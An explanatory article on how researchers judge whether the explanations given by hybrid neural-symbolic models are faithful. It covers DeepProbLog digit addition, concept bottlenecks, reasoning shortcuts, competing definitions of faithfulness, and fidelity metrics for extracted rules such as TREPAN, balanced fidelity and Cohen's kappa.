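# Measuring whether explanations of hybrid neural-symbolic models are faithful

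## Hybrid models and the explanations they give

A hybrid neural-symbolic model is a machine-learning system that combines a neural network with an explicit symbolic part, such as a set of logical rules, to produce an answer. The neural network handles raw data like photographs or text. The symbolic part handles statements that people can write down, such as "there is a red light" or "the first digit is a 3". Researchers also call the field neuro-symbolic AI.

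Much of the appeal of hybrid models is that they offer explanations. An ordinary neural network spreads what it has learned over millions of numerical weights, and nobody can read the reason for an answer from them. A hybrid model has named concepts and rules that people can read, and its builders present these as the reason for each answer. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model actually reached its answer, but a rule printed next to an answer can reflect little of that process.

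### A car that must stop

In most hybrid models, a perception network turns the raw input into concepts, which are human-named values such as "red light: yes". A reasoner then computes the answer from the concepts. The reasoner may be a list of rules, a program, a solver or a simple classifier.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the layout with a car that must stop or go based on a dashcam image. The perception network outputs a probability for each of three concepts: red light, pedestrian and green light. The reasoner has one rule, that the car stops if and only if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Suppose the network outputs 0.9 for the red light, 0.2 for the pedestrian and 0.1 for the green light. The car may go only if the red light and the pedestrian are both absent, which has probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 if the concepts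 are independent. The probability of "stop" is therefore 0.92. The green light has no effect because it is not in the rule.

An earlier paper, *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), used the same car and added an ambulance, which reuses the car's concepts but may ignore red lights in an emergency. The car's rule treats red lights and pedestrians the same way, so a perception network that labels pedestrians as red lights still makes the car stop at the right moments. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. An ambulance using the same network could hit a pedestrian in an emergency because it would ignore the supposed red light.

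Two models can display the same rules and concept values and still compute different results. Some hybrid models use fuzzy logic, in which statements have degrees of truth between 0 and 1 rather than probabilities. One common fuzzy "or", used in the examples in *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (De Smet and De Raedt, 2025), adds the two values and caps the result at 1. With 0.9 and 0.2 it gives 1, whereas the probabilistic reasoner gave 0.92.

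### Adding two handwritten digits

The other standard example is digit addition. The input is two images of handwritten digits, and the only label is the sum of the digits. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, solved the task with DeepProbLog, a logic programming language in which a neural network can supply the probabilities of some facts. Their program has two lines. The first declares that a network assigns each image a probability for every digit from 0 to 9. The second defines two images as adding up to Z if the first image shows some digit N1, the second image shows some digit N2, and Z is N1 + N2.

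Take an image of a 0 and an image of a 1, and ask for the probability that they add up to 1. DeepProbLog works backwards from the question. Only 0 + 1 and 1 + 0 can give 1, so it discards every other digit. Then it runs the network on the pixels of each image. In the paper's example the network gives the first image 0.8 for "0" and 0.1 for "1", and the second image 0.2 for "0" and 0.6 for "1". (What is left over, 0.1 and 0.2, sits on the digits from 2 to 9 and cannot contribute.) Each way of reaching the sum contributes a product, and the reasoner adds the products:

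P(sum = 1) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.48 + 0.02 = 0.50

The general form is the same with more terms:

P(sum = y) = Σ p(first digit = a) · p(second digit = b), over all pairs with a + b = y

A sum of 9 has ten such pairs. DeepProbLog compiles the calculation into a circuit of additions and multiplications. The circuit is differentiable, so training can use an error in the sum to correct the network that read the digits. Here the correct label is 1, so training adjusts the network to raise the probability of 0.50. A small increase in the first image's probability of "0" raises the result by 0.6 times as much, while the same increase in its probability of "1" raises it by 0.2 times as much. The training signal at the first image is therefore three times as strong for "0" as for "1". Over thousands of pairs, the network can learn to read the digits without labels for individual digits.

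With 30,000 training pairs, DeepProbLog got 97.2% of test sums right, against 93.5% for a plain convolutional network that classified each pair of images into one of the 19 possible sums. With only 300 pairs, the figures were 67.2% and 23.6%, although DeepProbLog's results at that size varied greatly from run to run. Manhaeve and colleagues also moved the trained digit network into a program for adding longer numbers. Without further training, it did about as well as a model trained on that task from the start, which is decent evidence that the network's label "3" stood for the digit 3 in those runs.

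### Four families

DeepProbLog belongs to the family in which *networks feed a logic program*. People usually write the rules, and training adjusts the network. Some related models use the rules only during training. Marconato and colleagues describe the semantic loss, a training penalty that grows as the network's outputs drift from the rules. At test time the network outputs the label directly, without using the rules. Presenting a rule as the explanation of such a model therefore describes what training encouraged, which may not be what the network computes. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, see an advantage in keeping the symbolic part explicit, since users can then inspect the reasoning as the model runs.

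*Concept bottleneck models* need no logic. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the model as f(g(x)), where g maps the input x to named concepts and f maps only those concepts to the label. They graded arthritis in knee X-rays from ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs, and identified 200 bird species from 112 attributes such as wing colour. The training data must label the concepts as well as the answers, whereas digit addition needs labels only for the answers. One can train g and f separately, train f on the outputs of g, or train both at once, in which case the labels also affect how g predicts the concepts. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can overwrite that value, and f recomputes the grade. For the X-rays, however, f was itself a small neural network, so she could read the concept values but not how f turned them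 into a grade.

*Differentiable rule learners* start without rules. Gradient descent, the usual procedure for training neural networks, sets numerical weights on candidate pieces of rules, and someone then reads the pieces with the largest weights as logical rules. Neural LP, the system in *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (2017), does this for databases of relations, such as who is whose brother. According to *GLIDR* (2025), Neural LP and similar systems count paths through the data and combine several lines of reasoning into one score, so it can be hard to extract rules that match what the weights compute. *TT-Sparse* (Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin, 2026) avoids this problem by building the network out of small truth tables, so that the whole model converts exactly into Boolean formulas.

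In the fourth family, *a language model hands a formal problem to a solver or a proof checker*. Marra and colleagues cite AlphaProof, a system for olympiad-level mathematics, and provers built around Lean, whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. The stopping car can serve as a toy example. Given the sentence "the light is green but someone is crossing", the language model writes that there is no red light and that there is a pedestrian, and a solver derives "stop". Every step of the derivation is valid, but the solver starts from what the language model wrote, so the steps would still be valid if the model had mistranslated the sentence.

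Whether a rule is correct is a separate question from whether it is faithful to the model. *DRUM* (2019) introduced a competitor to Neural LP and compared the rules that the two systems learned about families. For both "wife" and "son", two of Neural LP's three top-ranked rules were logically incorrect. One of them made B the son of A whenever B was A's brother. *DRUM* traces the error to Neural LP's design, which forces the second-ranked rule to share a component with the first. The rule is false about families, but printing it still describes the model accurately if the model gives it the weight its rank implies.

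### Rules from ordinary networks, and what counts as neural-symbolic

An older way to get rules out of a neural network is to train the network as usual, then build a decision tree or a set of if-then rules that imitates it. This imitation, called a surrogate, takes no part in producing the network's answers, so the pair is not a hybrid model in the sense above. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026), in *Symbols and Neurons*, trace this kind of work back to the 1990s and early 2000s. They review 273 studies on symbolic explanation in deep learning published between January 2017 and June 2025, and class 79 as extraction, 71 as injection (putting symbolic knowledge into a network during training) and 123 as hybrids, with a marked shift towards hybrids after 2020.

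Authors disagree about how much of this counts as neural-symbolic. Agiollo and Omicini (2023), in *Measuring Trustworthiness in Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, include both extraction and injection. The survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes the Go program AlphaGo because its neural networks speed up a symbolic search. The computer scientist Henry Kautz proposed a scheme of six types. Stan and colleagues read the loosest type as including language models, since their inputs and outputs are both symbols.

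De Smet and De Raedt propose a stricter definition, saying that the field has no generally accepted formal one. Their definition requires a logic, which gives a value to each possible assignment of values to the symbols, and a belief function, which gives each assignment a weight. Inference multiplies the value by the weight and sums over all assignments. In digit addition, for example, there are 100 possible pairs of digits. The logic gives 1 to the pairs with the right sum and 0 to the rest, and the belief is the product of the network's probabilities for the two digits. Their table of 26 systems that fit the definition includes DeepProbLog and Neural LP but no concept bottleneck model. Whether a model fits matters little for judging its explanations, because users have to trust a layer of named concepts in both a concept bottleneck model and a DeepProbLog program.

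### What the user gets to see

The explanations take several forms. A *rule set* states conditions and outcomes, as in "stop if and only if there is a red light or a pedestrian". A *proof*, or the trace of a program, lists the steps behind a particular answer. In the digits example, one proof is that the first image is a 0, the second is a 1, and 0 + 1 = 1. That proof supplies 0.48 of the total probability of 0.50, so a display that shows only the strongest proof leaves out the other 0.02. A *list of concept values* gives a number for each concept, such as 0.9 for red light, 0.2 for pedestrian and 0.1 for green light.

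The last common form is a *ranking of input features* by how much each mattered. Marconato and colleagues mention gradient-based methods, which can rank the concepts. In the car, a small rise in the red-light probability raises the probability of "stop" by 0.8 times as much, a small rise in the pedestrian probability raises it by 0.1 times as much, and the green light has no effect. The ranking is therefore red light, pedestrian, green light. Other methods work on the raw input. Two widely used ones, LIME and SHAP, approximate a complex model around a single input with a simpler model and take each feature's importance from the simpler model.

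Some of these explanations are local: they account for one answer to one input. The digit proof and the concept values for one dashcam image are both local. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour on every input, as the stopping rule does for the car's reasoner. A local explanation can be correct without helping to predict what the model does on other inputs. "It stopped because of the red light" may be right about one image but useless for predicting the answer to the next, where the light is green and a child is on the crossing.

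Stan and colleagues distinguish interpretability by design from post-hoc explanation. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, was interpretable by design because it reached its diagnoses by applying rules and could list the rules it had applied. LIME, SHAP and decision-tree extraction are post-hoc methods. They run separately after training, and they can misdescribe a model even when it works perfectly.

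In a hybrid model, a built-in explanation covers only part of the computation. It seems safer for that part because what it shows is also what does the computing. Marra and colleagues acknowledge that the trace of an explicit reasoner is faithful to the symbolic computation, but add that it does not explain how the network produced its symbols. The car's rule fully explains the step from 0.9 and 0.2 to "stop". Explaining why the network gave the red light 0.9 requires an after-the-fact method that goes back to the pixels, as with any other neural network.

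## What faithfulness means

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave this definition for language-processing models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still describes faithfulness as how closely an explanation reflects the underlying computation. Faithfulness does not depend on whether the explanation convinces people, whether the answer is right, or whether the explanation is true about the world.

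### What faithfulness is not

Jacovi and Goldberg use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people. Suppose the maker of the stopping car adds a text generator trained on human drivers' comments about similar scenes. The car stops because its network reported a red light, and the generator writes that a child was about to step off the kerb. A passenger may well believe this explanation, but nothing in the generator's training ties its sentences to what the car computed. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the attached explanation describes the model's reasoning.

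Unfaithful explanations can be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the answers with the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Sun therefore treats utility (whether an explanation helps users reach their goals) as a third quality, alongside faithfulness and plausibility.

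A wrong answer can have a faithful explanation. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) gives an example from CLEVR, a collection of questions about pictures of simple solids. A large pretrained network listed the objects in a picture, and a program computed the answer from the list. The answer, "rubber", was wrong because the network had mistaken a green cylinder for rubber, and anyone who read the list could see this error. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against scoring faithfulness with human-provided correct labels because these reward an explanation for matching what the model should have done.

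Faithfulness is also separate from truth about the world. *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* (Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) describes a toy model, built with the rule learner DRUM, that diagnoses flu in Alice if and only if she has been in contact with at least two flu patients. Stating that condition explains the model perfectly, but the condition is a poor way to diagnose flu because it ignores Alice's symptoms. A textbook rule about fever and aching muscles would be a better way to diagnose flu, but it would be an unfaithful explanation of this model.

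Asking people whether an explanation looks right does not establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone able to judge faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, add that a reader who sees a strange explanation cannot tell whether the model reasoned badly or the explanation method misreported a sound model. A sensible-looking explanation is also inconclusive, because a faulty method may make a faulty model's reasoning look sound.

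### Why researchers rely on proxies

Engineers can print every weight in a network and every multiplication it performs, but this record doesn't give a reason for the network's output. There is also no agreed way to check whether the record matches an explanation such as "the car stopped because of the red light". Dembinsky and colleagues describe this as a lack of ground truth for explanations. Researchers therefore test whether an explanation has the consequences that a faithful one should have.

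Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions underneath these tests:

- Two models give the same answers if and only if they reason the same way. On this assumption, one can treat a rule set as a model in its own right and count how often it agrees with the original, which gives its fidelity.
- A model decides similarly on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation that changes sharply after a tiny change in the input is then suspect, which is the idea behind stability metrics.
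- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. Deleting the parts that an explanation marks as important should then change the answer.

Dembinsky and colleagues point out that different models can make the same prediction for different reasons. For example, a car that stops whenever the vehicle ahead brakes could agree with the rule "stop at red lights" on nearly every image from a busy street. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) separates external fidelity (agreement on answers) from internal fidelity (agreement on the decision process) and notes that the first does not guarantee the second.

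Jacovi and Goldberg also propose measuring how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs, instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. The car's explanations, for example, might be reliable by day but not at night. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information and must differ from that reasoning on some inputs. Anyone who looks for a counterexample will probably find one, and they complain that much of the literature had done little more than look for them.

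*Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) calls importance scores qualitatively faithful if they get the direction of each feature's effect right, and quantitatively faithful if they also get the size right. In the stopping-car example, where the red light has probability 0.9 and the pedestrian 0.2, a small change in the red-light probability changes the answer eight times as much as the same change in the pedestrian probability. An explanation that scores the red light 3 and the pedestrian 2 gets both directions right but the sizes wrong.

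*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) observes that most earlier work defined faithfulness either informally or through specific tests, and proposes a definition that includes a tolerance. Importance scores must predict, within that tolerance, how altering the input changes the model's output. The model must also have been trained on inputs with such alterations, since its output for a half-deleted image may reveal little about how it processes whole ones. An explanation is therefore faithful only for the chosen alterations and tolerance.

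### The argument for faithfulness by construction

Hybrid models seem to avoid the problem of approximation, because the rules they show are supposed to be the rules they compute with. In *Logic-LM* (2023), for instance, a language model translates a problem into symbolic form and a solver derives the answer. The paper describes the reasoning as guaranteed to be faithful as long as the translation is correct. *Moxia* (2026) claims "faithful derivations by construction" for a system that solves mathematical problems. The component that writes the explanation cannot access the problem and can only describe steps already in the computation trace. Of the 4,780 correct answers on the test set, 4,770 came with such a derivation.

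The general argument runs as follows:

1. The reasoner computes the answer from the concepts alone.
2. The rules on display are the rules that the reasoner applies.
3. The concepts mean what their names say.

Therefore the explanation tells the reader why the model answered as it did.

The argument is good when its premises are true, but each premise is a claim about a particular model. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating "inherently interpretable" as a claim to verify, with the same tests that researchers apply to after-the-fact explanations. They cite attention, a mechanism that weighs parts of a network's input against one another. Researchers once considered it inherently interpretable, but later work cast doubt on its faithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) likewise cautions that an inherently interpretable design does not guarantee faithful reasoning in language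 models, though it makes spurious steps easier to find.

### The answer comes from the concepts alone

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) uses this premise to define a concept bottleneck model, whose predicted class must depend on the input only through the predicted concepts. The premise is false if the model has a bypass, which carries other information from the input to the prediction. Suppose the car's network also passes the reasoner an unnamed number that happens to track brake lights ahead. The car stops behind a braking lorry while the display shows scores of 0.1 for the red light and 0.1 for the pedestrian, and nothing on the display explains why it stopped.

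Some designers deliberately add a bypass, usually called a "side channel", because a short list of concepts rarely contains everything needed for the task. According to *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025), a model that relies more on its side channel becomes more accurate and less interpretable. The paper measures the loss of interpretability with a score based on a "bottleneck mode", in which the model's predictions depend only on the concepts.

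*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that a side channel can cause a model to ignore its concepts. Its remedy is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the side channel during training. Higher dropout rates made the models rely more on the concepts. At a low rate of 0.1, the models lost their interpretability once roughly 40% of the concepts were removed. Whether a model uses its concepts can therefore depend on a training setting that users don't see.

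Intervention tests check for a bypass by changing the concept values and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly. Concept completeness measures how much of the model's accuracy the concepts can recover on their own, which helps to judge how much accuracy the model could gain from a bypass. But extra information can also pass through the concept values themselves. For example, the difference between 0.91 and 0.93 for "red light" might carry information about the traffic ahead that has nothing to do with red lights. This is called leakage, and it is measured with separate metrics.

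### The displayed rules are the rules that run

For a DeepProbLog program this premise is easy to check, because the system executes the same two lines that define addition. The premise fails when the display shows a surrogate or only the strongest of several proofs. It can also fail, less obviously, with differentiable rule learners.

The flu model of Wang and colleagues gives a weight of 1 to the chain "Alice was in contact with someone, and that person has flu". It adds up the weights over all such people and predicts flu if the total exceeds 1.5. One sick contact gives a total of 1, so the model predicts flu only if Alice has at least two. The usual method for extracting rules from DRUM multiplies the weights along the chain and prints every rule that scores above a chosen cut-off. This rule scores 1, so with a cut-off of 0.5 the method prints that Alice has flu if *any* contact has flu.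 A doctor who relied on the printed rule would expect the model to diagnose flu after one sick contact, but it would not.

In *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik (2022) found that the rules extracted from the related system Neural LP could derive facts that the model did not predict, and could miss facts that it did predict. They also remark that researchers often claimed, without justification, that such rules "explain" the model. Measuring fidelity checks whether the rules match the model on a sample of cases. A proof of soundness and completeness, where one is possible, gives a much stronger guarantee because it covers every possible input.

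An explanation that shows the true steps of a model's reasoning may still omit part of the computation. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) gives the example of NLProlog, a theorem prover for text. The steps of its proofs are readable, but inside each step the system scores the similarity of text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent phrases), and this scoring is opaque.

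### The concepts mean what their names say

In ordinary logic programming, people name a symbol and then use it accordingly, so its name and meaning match by construction. Marconato and colleagues suggest that this leads people to expect the same of hybrid models, where training determines a symbol's meaning, which need not match its name. In digit addition, for example, a network might use the ten symbols for the left digit to represent the right digit, and vice versa, and every sum would still be correct.

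Marra and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a model receives three images of digits and no information about them except that the first two digits must add up to the third. The model can satisfy this rule by labeling every image 0, since 0 + 0 = 0.

These are reasoning shortcuts, and accuracy on the final answer does not reveal them. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) shows that even random, meaningless "concepts" can give competitive accuracy, because enough random measurements of a network's internal state preserve most of the information in it. The direct test is concept correctness, which compares the predicted concepts with their true labels. This is often impossible in practice, because many hybrid models are attractive for not needing such labels.

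Marconato and colleagues return to the example of the car that has learned to treat pedestrians as red lights. When it stops for a pedestrian, its explanation would refer to a red light that is not there. Whether that explanation is faithful depends on how "red light" is read. It is accurate about the variable called "red light", which was high and, through the rule, made the car stop. But a passenger would take the words in their ordinary sense and form a false belief about what the car responded to. Similarly, when the language model in *Logic-LM* mistranslates a problem, the derivation is accurate about the solver but answers a different question from the user's.

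### What the argument supports

Marra and colleagues accept the argument only for the symbolic part of the model. They consider the explanation faithful to what the reasoner computes, but it does not show how the network arrived at its symbols. In the CLEVR case, the list of objects shows that the network classified the cylinder as rubber, but not why. To find out why, Marra and colleagues suggest complementary methods that examine the network's internal computation, such as identifying its circuits.

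Even if all its premises are true, the argument's conclusion is slightly too strong, because the explanation shows only why the model answered as it did given the concept values that the network supplied. Marra and colleagues also call a hybrid model interpretable by design only if its symbols mean the same thing in the neural and symbolic parts and its symbolic reasoning has bounded complexity. The limit on complexity is meant to help the reader, since a proof with a million steps could satisfy every premise and still be too long to follow.

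### Different uses of the word

Some of the disagreement over whether hybrid models are faithful comes from the word "faithful", which Potyka and colleagues call rather vague. Dembinsky and colleagues report that authors often use "faithfulness", "truthfulness" and "fidelity" interchangeably. They use "fidelity" to mean that an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg use it to mean how often an explanation reproduces the model's answers. In Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, a surrogate can have a fidelity of 100% on a test set and still be unfaithful.

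Wang and colleagues call rules faithful if they are sound and complete for a model. Schmalwasser and colleagues apply the word to the step that turns a network's activations into concepts, which is faithful if it minimises the expected error against the true concepts. They note that work on information leakage uses similar terms differently. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) studies small language models that write out a reasoning step before the answer. It counts the reasoning as faithful if the step and the answer are both correct. It also gives a stricter definition, under which the answer must depend only on the written step.

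Definitions of faithfulness that use true labels conflict with the advice of Jacovi and Goldberg, who argue against testing faithfulness by what the model should have done. Their advice is sound for the explanation as a whole. But a concept's name implies a claim about the input, and true labels are the natural way to check that claim. Calling the accuracy of that claim "concept correctness" rather than faithfulness avoids the conflict.

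The table applies four of these usages to the car that labels pedestrians as red lights, when it stops for a pedestrian.

| Literature | What "faithful" means | Is the car's explanation faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation in general (Jacovi and Goldberg) | The explanation reflects how the model reached its answer | In part: the rule is the one that ran, but "red light" misleads the reader |
| Rule learning (Wang and colleagues) | The rules derive exactly what the model predicts, on every input | Yes, for the step from concepts to answer |
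| Post-hoc concept bottlenecks (Schmalwasser and colleagues) | The predicted concepts match the true concepts | No |
| Step-by-step reasoning in language models (*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*) | The written step and the answer both match the correct ones | No: the answer is right and the step is wrong |

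## Fidelity as agreement on test cases

The simplest way to test extracted rules is to run them and the model on the same inputs and count how often the answers match. The share of matches is the rules' fidelity. If M(x) is the model's answer to input x, and R(x) is the answer that the rules give, then

fidelity = (number of test inputs with R(x) = M(x)) / (number of test inputs)

Researchers can calculate this without correct labels, because it compares the rules with the model and not with the world. They also don't need to look inside the model. The test therefore works for a surrogate decision tree and for rules that someone has read off the weights of a differentiable rule learner. It can also cover one part of a hybrid model. In the concept bottleneck model for knee X-rays, a small neural network turned ten concept values into a grade. To score rules that describe this last step, x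 would be the concept values and M the small network. (Some papers also use "fidelity" for scores that come from deleting parts of the input, which are a different kind of test.)

### Four criteria for extracted rules

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle made fidelity one of four criteria in a 1995 survey of rule extraction. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, called these criteria the field's prevailing framework. Of the other three, accuracy is the share of test inputs the rules classify correctly, consistency is how similarly rules extracted after separate training runs classify the test inputs, and comprehensibility is usually a count of the rules and of the conditions in each rule. Stan and colleagues found that rule sets and decision trees were the dominant symbolic explanations in research up to mid-2025, but that evaluation methods differed widely. They recommend reporting faithfulness alongside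 accuracy.

Zhou pointed out that fidelity and accuracy can conflict. If a network refuses a loan that the bank should have granted, rules that also refuse it gain fidelity but lose accuracy. Rules with 100% fidelity reproduce every mistake the network makes. Zhou concluded that people should ignore fidelity if they want a readable classifier and ignore accuracy if they want to understand the network, because rules that do better than the network do not show how it works.

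Consistency can be low even when fidelity is high. In *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019) added a training penalty that made networks easier for small decision trees to copy. For one task, predicting whether diabetes patients would return to hospital, they trained ten networks with the same penalty setting but different random starting weights, and extracted a tree from each. The trees matched their own networks on about 98% of test cases, but all ten trees gave the same answer on only 59%. Since each tree was so close to its network, much of this disagreement must have come from the networks.

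On the same task, the penalty raised the fidelity of the extracted trees from 81% to 92%. This helps someone who can retrain the network, but it does not help explain the original network, because training with the penalty produced a different one.

### How TREPAN builds a tree

TREPAN is an algorithm from the mid-1990s that extracts a decision tree from a trained network. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, use the network as an oracle, meaning that the algorithm can run it on any input to find out its answer. The tree grows as follows:

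1. TREPAN runs the network on every training example and replaces the example's label with the network's answer. The tree starts as a single leaf that holds all the examples.
2. TREPAN picks the leaf with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity). Reach is the estimated share of inputs that end up at the leaf, and fidelity is the tree's estimated agreement with the network on those inputs. A leaf with 40% of the inputs and 90% fidelity scores 0.04. A leaf with 10% of the inputs and 50% fidelity scores 0.05, so TREPAN works on that one first.
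3. Few training examples may reach a leaf deep in the tree, so TREPAN generates more. It draws a value for each feature according to how common that value is in the training data, keeps to the conditions on the path to the leaf, and runs the network on the result. In the experiments it considered at least 1,000 examples before each choice.
4. TREPAN looks for the test that best separates the network's answers. It starts with the best single condition and tries to extend it into an "m-of-n" test, such as "at least two of: steady income, no missed payments, owns a home".
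5. A new leaf is final if the network almost certainly gives nearly all the inputs there the same answer. Otherwise it joins the queue. TREPAN stops when the queue is empty or the tree reaches a size limit, which was 15 tests in the experiments.

Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity on test examples from four data sets. It was 95.9% for predicting US Congress members' party from their votes, 94.1% for heart disease, 92.4% for finding protein-coding regions in DNA, and 85.7% for recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins. The trees had between 9 and 12 tests on average.

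Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, attributed the weaker promoter result to the form of the explanation. The promoter networks gave significant weight to many of the 57 features, and only a fairly large decision tree can represent such a function. Low fidelity can therefore mean that a small tree cannot represent the network's behaviour, however well the algorithm searches.

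### The number of rules that full agreement takes

A method can reach 100% fidelity by working from the network's weights instead of its answers. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) does this for networks whose inputs are categories, such as colour or size. Many networks use neurons whose output is zero until their weighted input passes a threshold, then rises in a straight line. For any such neuron, the inputs fall into groups within which the output is a linear function. NN2Rules finds the groups for the first layer, combines them for the next layer, and continues until it has a list of conditions for the final answer.

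Lal and Mithal illustrate the method with a tiny network that classifies tomatoes as ripe or not. The network adds the outputs of its two hidden neurons, subtracts 1, and classifies the tomato as ripe if the result is at least zero. For a red, medium tomato, both neurons output 1, so the result is 1 and the tomato is ripe. For a red, small tomato, both output 0, so the result is −1 and the tomato is not ripe. Working through all the combinations gives the exact rule that a tomato is ripe if and only if it is red and either medium or big.

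Real data produced much longer lists. Lal and Mithal ran the method on four networks with just nine hidden neurons each. They compared the full list of rules for a positive answer with a shortened list of only the rules that applied to at least one training example.

| Data set | Rules in full list (100% fidelity) | Rules in shortened list | Fidelity of shortened list | Distinct positive cases in training data |
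|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 1,793 |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 344 |
| Nursery | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 6,663 |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 414 |

For Adult Income, the last 0.8 percentage points of fidelity required more than 12,000 extra rules. The full list was seven times as long as a list of every distinct positive case in the training data, although such a list would not cover new cases. Lal and Mithal attribute some of the length to a shortcut in their method, which always considers the features in the same order and so splits some rules into several narrower ones.

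A shorter tree is not always a better explanation. One tree that Schaaf and colleagues extracted classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous by testing only whether they had an odour. The researchers judged that this tree contained too little information to support conclusions about the network.

### When one answer is much more common

Suppose a network decides 1,000 loan applications and approves 950 of them. A rule set that approves everyone matches the network on all 950 approvals and none of the 50 refusals, so its fidelity is 95%, even though it contains no information about why the network refuses anyone.

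A second rule set matches the network on 900 of the 950 approvals and 45 of the 50 refusals. It agrees with the network in 945 of 1,000 cases, so its fidelity is 94.5%. It ranks below the first rule set even though it identifies nine out of ten refusals.

One correction is *balanced fidelity*, which calculates the agreement separately for each of the model's answers and then takes the average:

- Approve everyone: (950/950 + 0/50) / 2 = 50%
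- Second rule set: (900/950 + 45/50) / 2 ≈ 92%

Another is *Cohen's kappa*, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters. It subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance if the two gave their answers independently but as often as they do now:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the rules that approve everyone, the chance agreement is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. This equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. The second rule set approves 905 applications and refuses 95. Its chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.905 + 0.05 × 0.095 = 0.8645, and kappa is (0.945 − 0.8645) / (1 − 0.8645) ≈ 0.59.

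The two corrected scores give different impressions of the second rule set. It refuses 95 applications, but the network refuses only 45 of those. More than half of the refusals it predicts are therefore wrong, which is hard to guess from a balanced fidelity of 92%. A table of how often each pair of answers occurs is more informative than any of the three scores.

Real rule lists often include something like a rule set that approves everyone. Rules learned from past data may not cover a new case, so the list needs a default answer. In *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, for example, the default is the most common class. For the loan network, a list with only the default "approve" would score 95%.

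### When rules and model are both accurate

Two models that are usually right will usually agree, even if neither was built to imitate the other. Lal and Mithal trained one decision tree on the correct labels, without using the network, and another on the network's answers, as a simplified version of TREPAN. Only the second tree was meant to explain the network, but on Adult Income the first had a fidelity of 94.1% and the second 94.9%. On Nursery, both scored 98.4%. The difference was large only on Contraception, where the network was right just 65% of the time. There, the first tree scored 82.0% and the second 93.6%.

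A fidelity of 94% on Adult Income is therefore weak evidence that a tree describes the network. Reporting the fidelity of a tree trained without the network alongside that of the extracted rules would show how much of the agreement comes from both models being accurate.

The model's errors are a harder test, because a rule set cannot match them just by being accurate. They are also the cases that someone debugging the model most wants to understand. On Cars, the simplified TREPAN tree matched the network on 95.1% of all test cases but on only 38.5% of the network's errors. The error scores on Cars are all multiples of one thirteenth, so they may be based on as few as 13 cases. Still, the original promoter experiment gave a similar result. The network was right on 90.6% of test cases, the tree on 87.6%, and they agreed on 85.7%. Since there were only two possible answers, these figures imply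 that the tree reproduced about 40% of the network's errors.

### The choice of test inputs

Fidelity depends on the test inputs as well as on the rules and the model. In the loan example, a small change in the mix of applicants can reverse the ranking of the two rule sets, even if the network and the rules stay the same. With 5% refusals, approving everyone scores 95% and the second rule set scores 94.5%. If the network refused 6% of the applications and each rule set kept the same agreement on approvals and on refusals, approving everyone would score 94.0% and the second rule set would still score about 94.5%. With 20% refusals, the scores would be 80% and 94%.

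Fidelity sometimes stays high when the test data differ from the data used to extract the explanation. Craven used TREPAN to explain a network that controlled lifts in a simulated ten-storey building, extracting a decision tree from data in which all the passengers were going down. The tree's fidelity was 89.4% on new data with the same traffic, 90.8% with traffic in both directions, and 91.9% when there was twice as much upward traffic.

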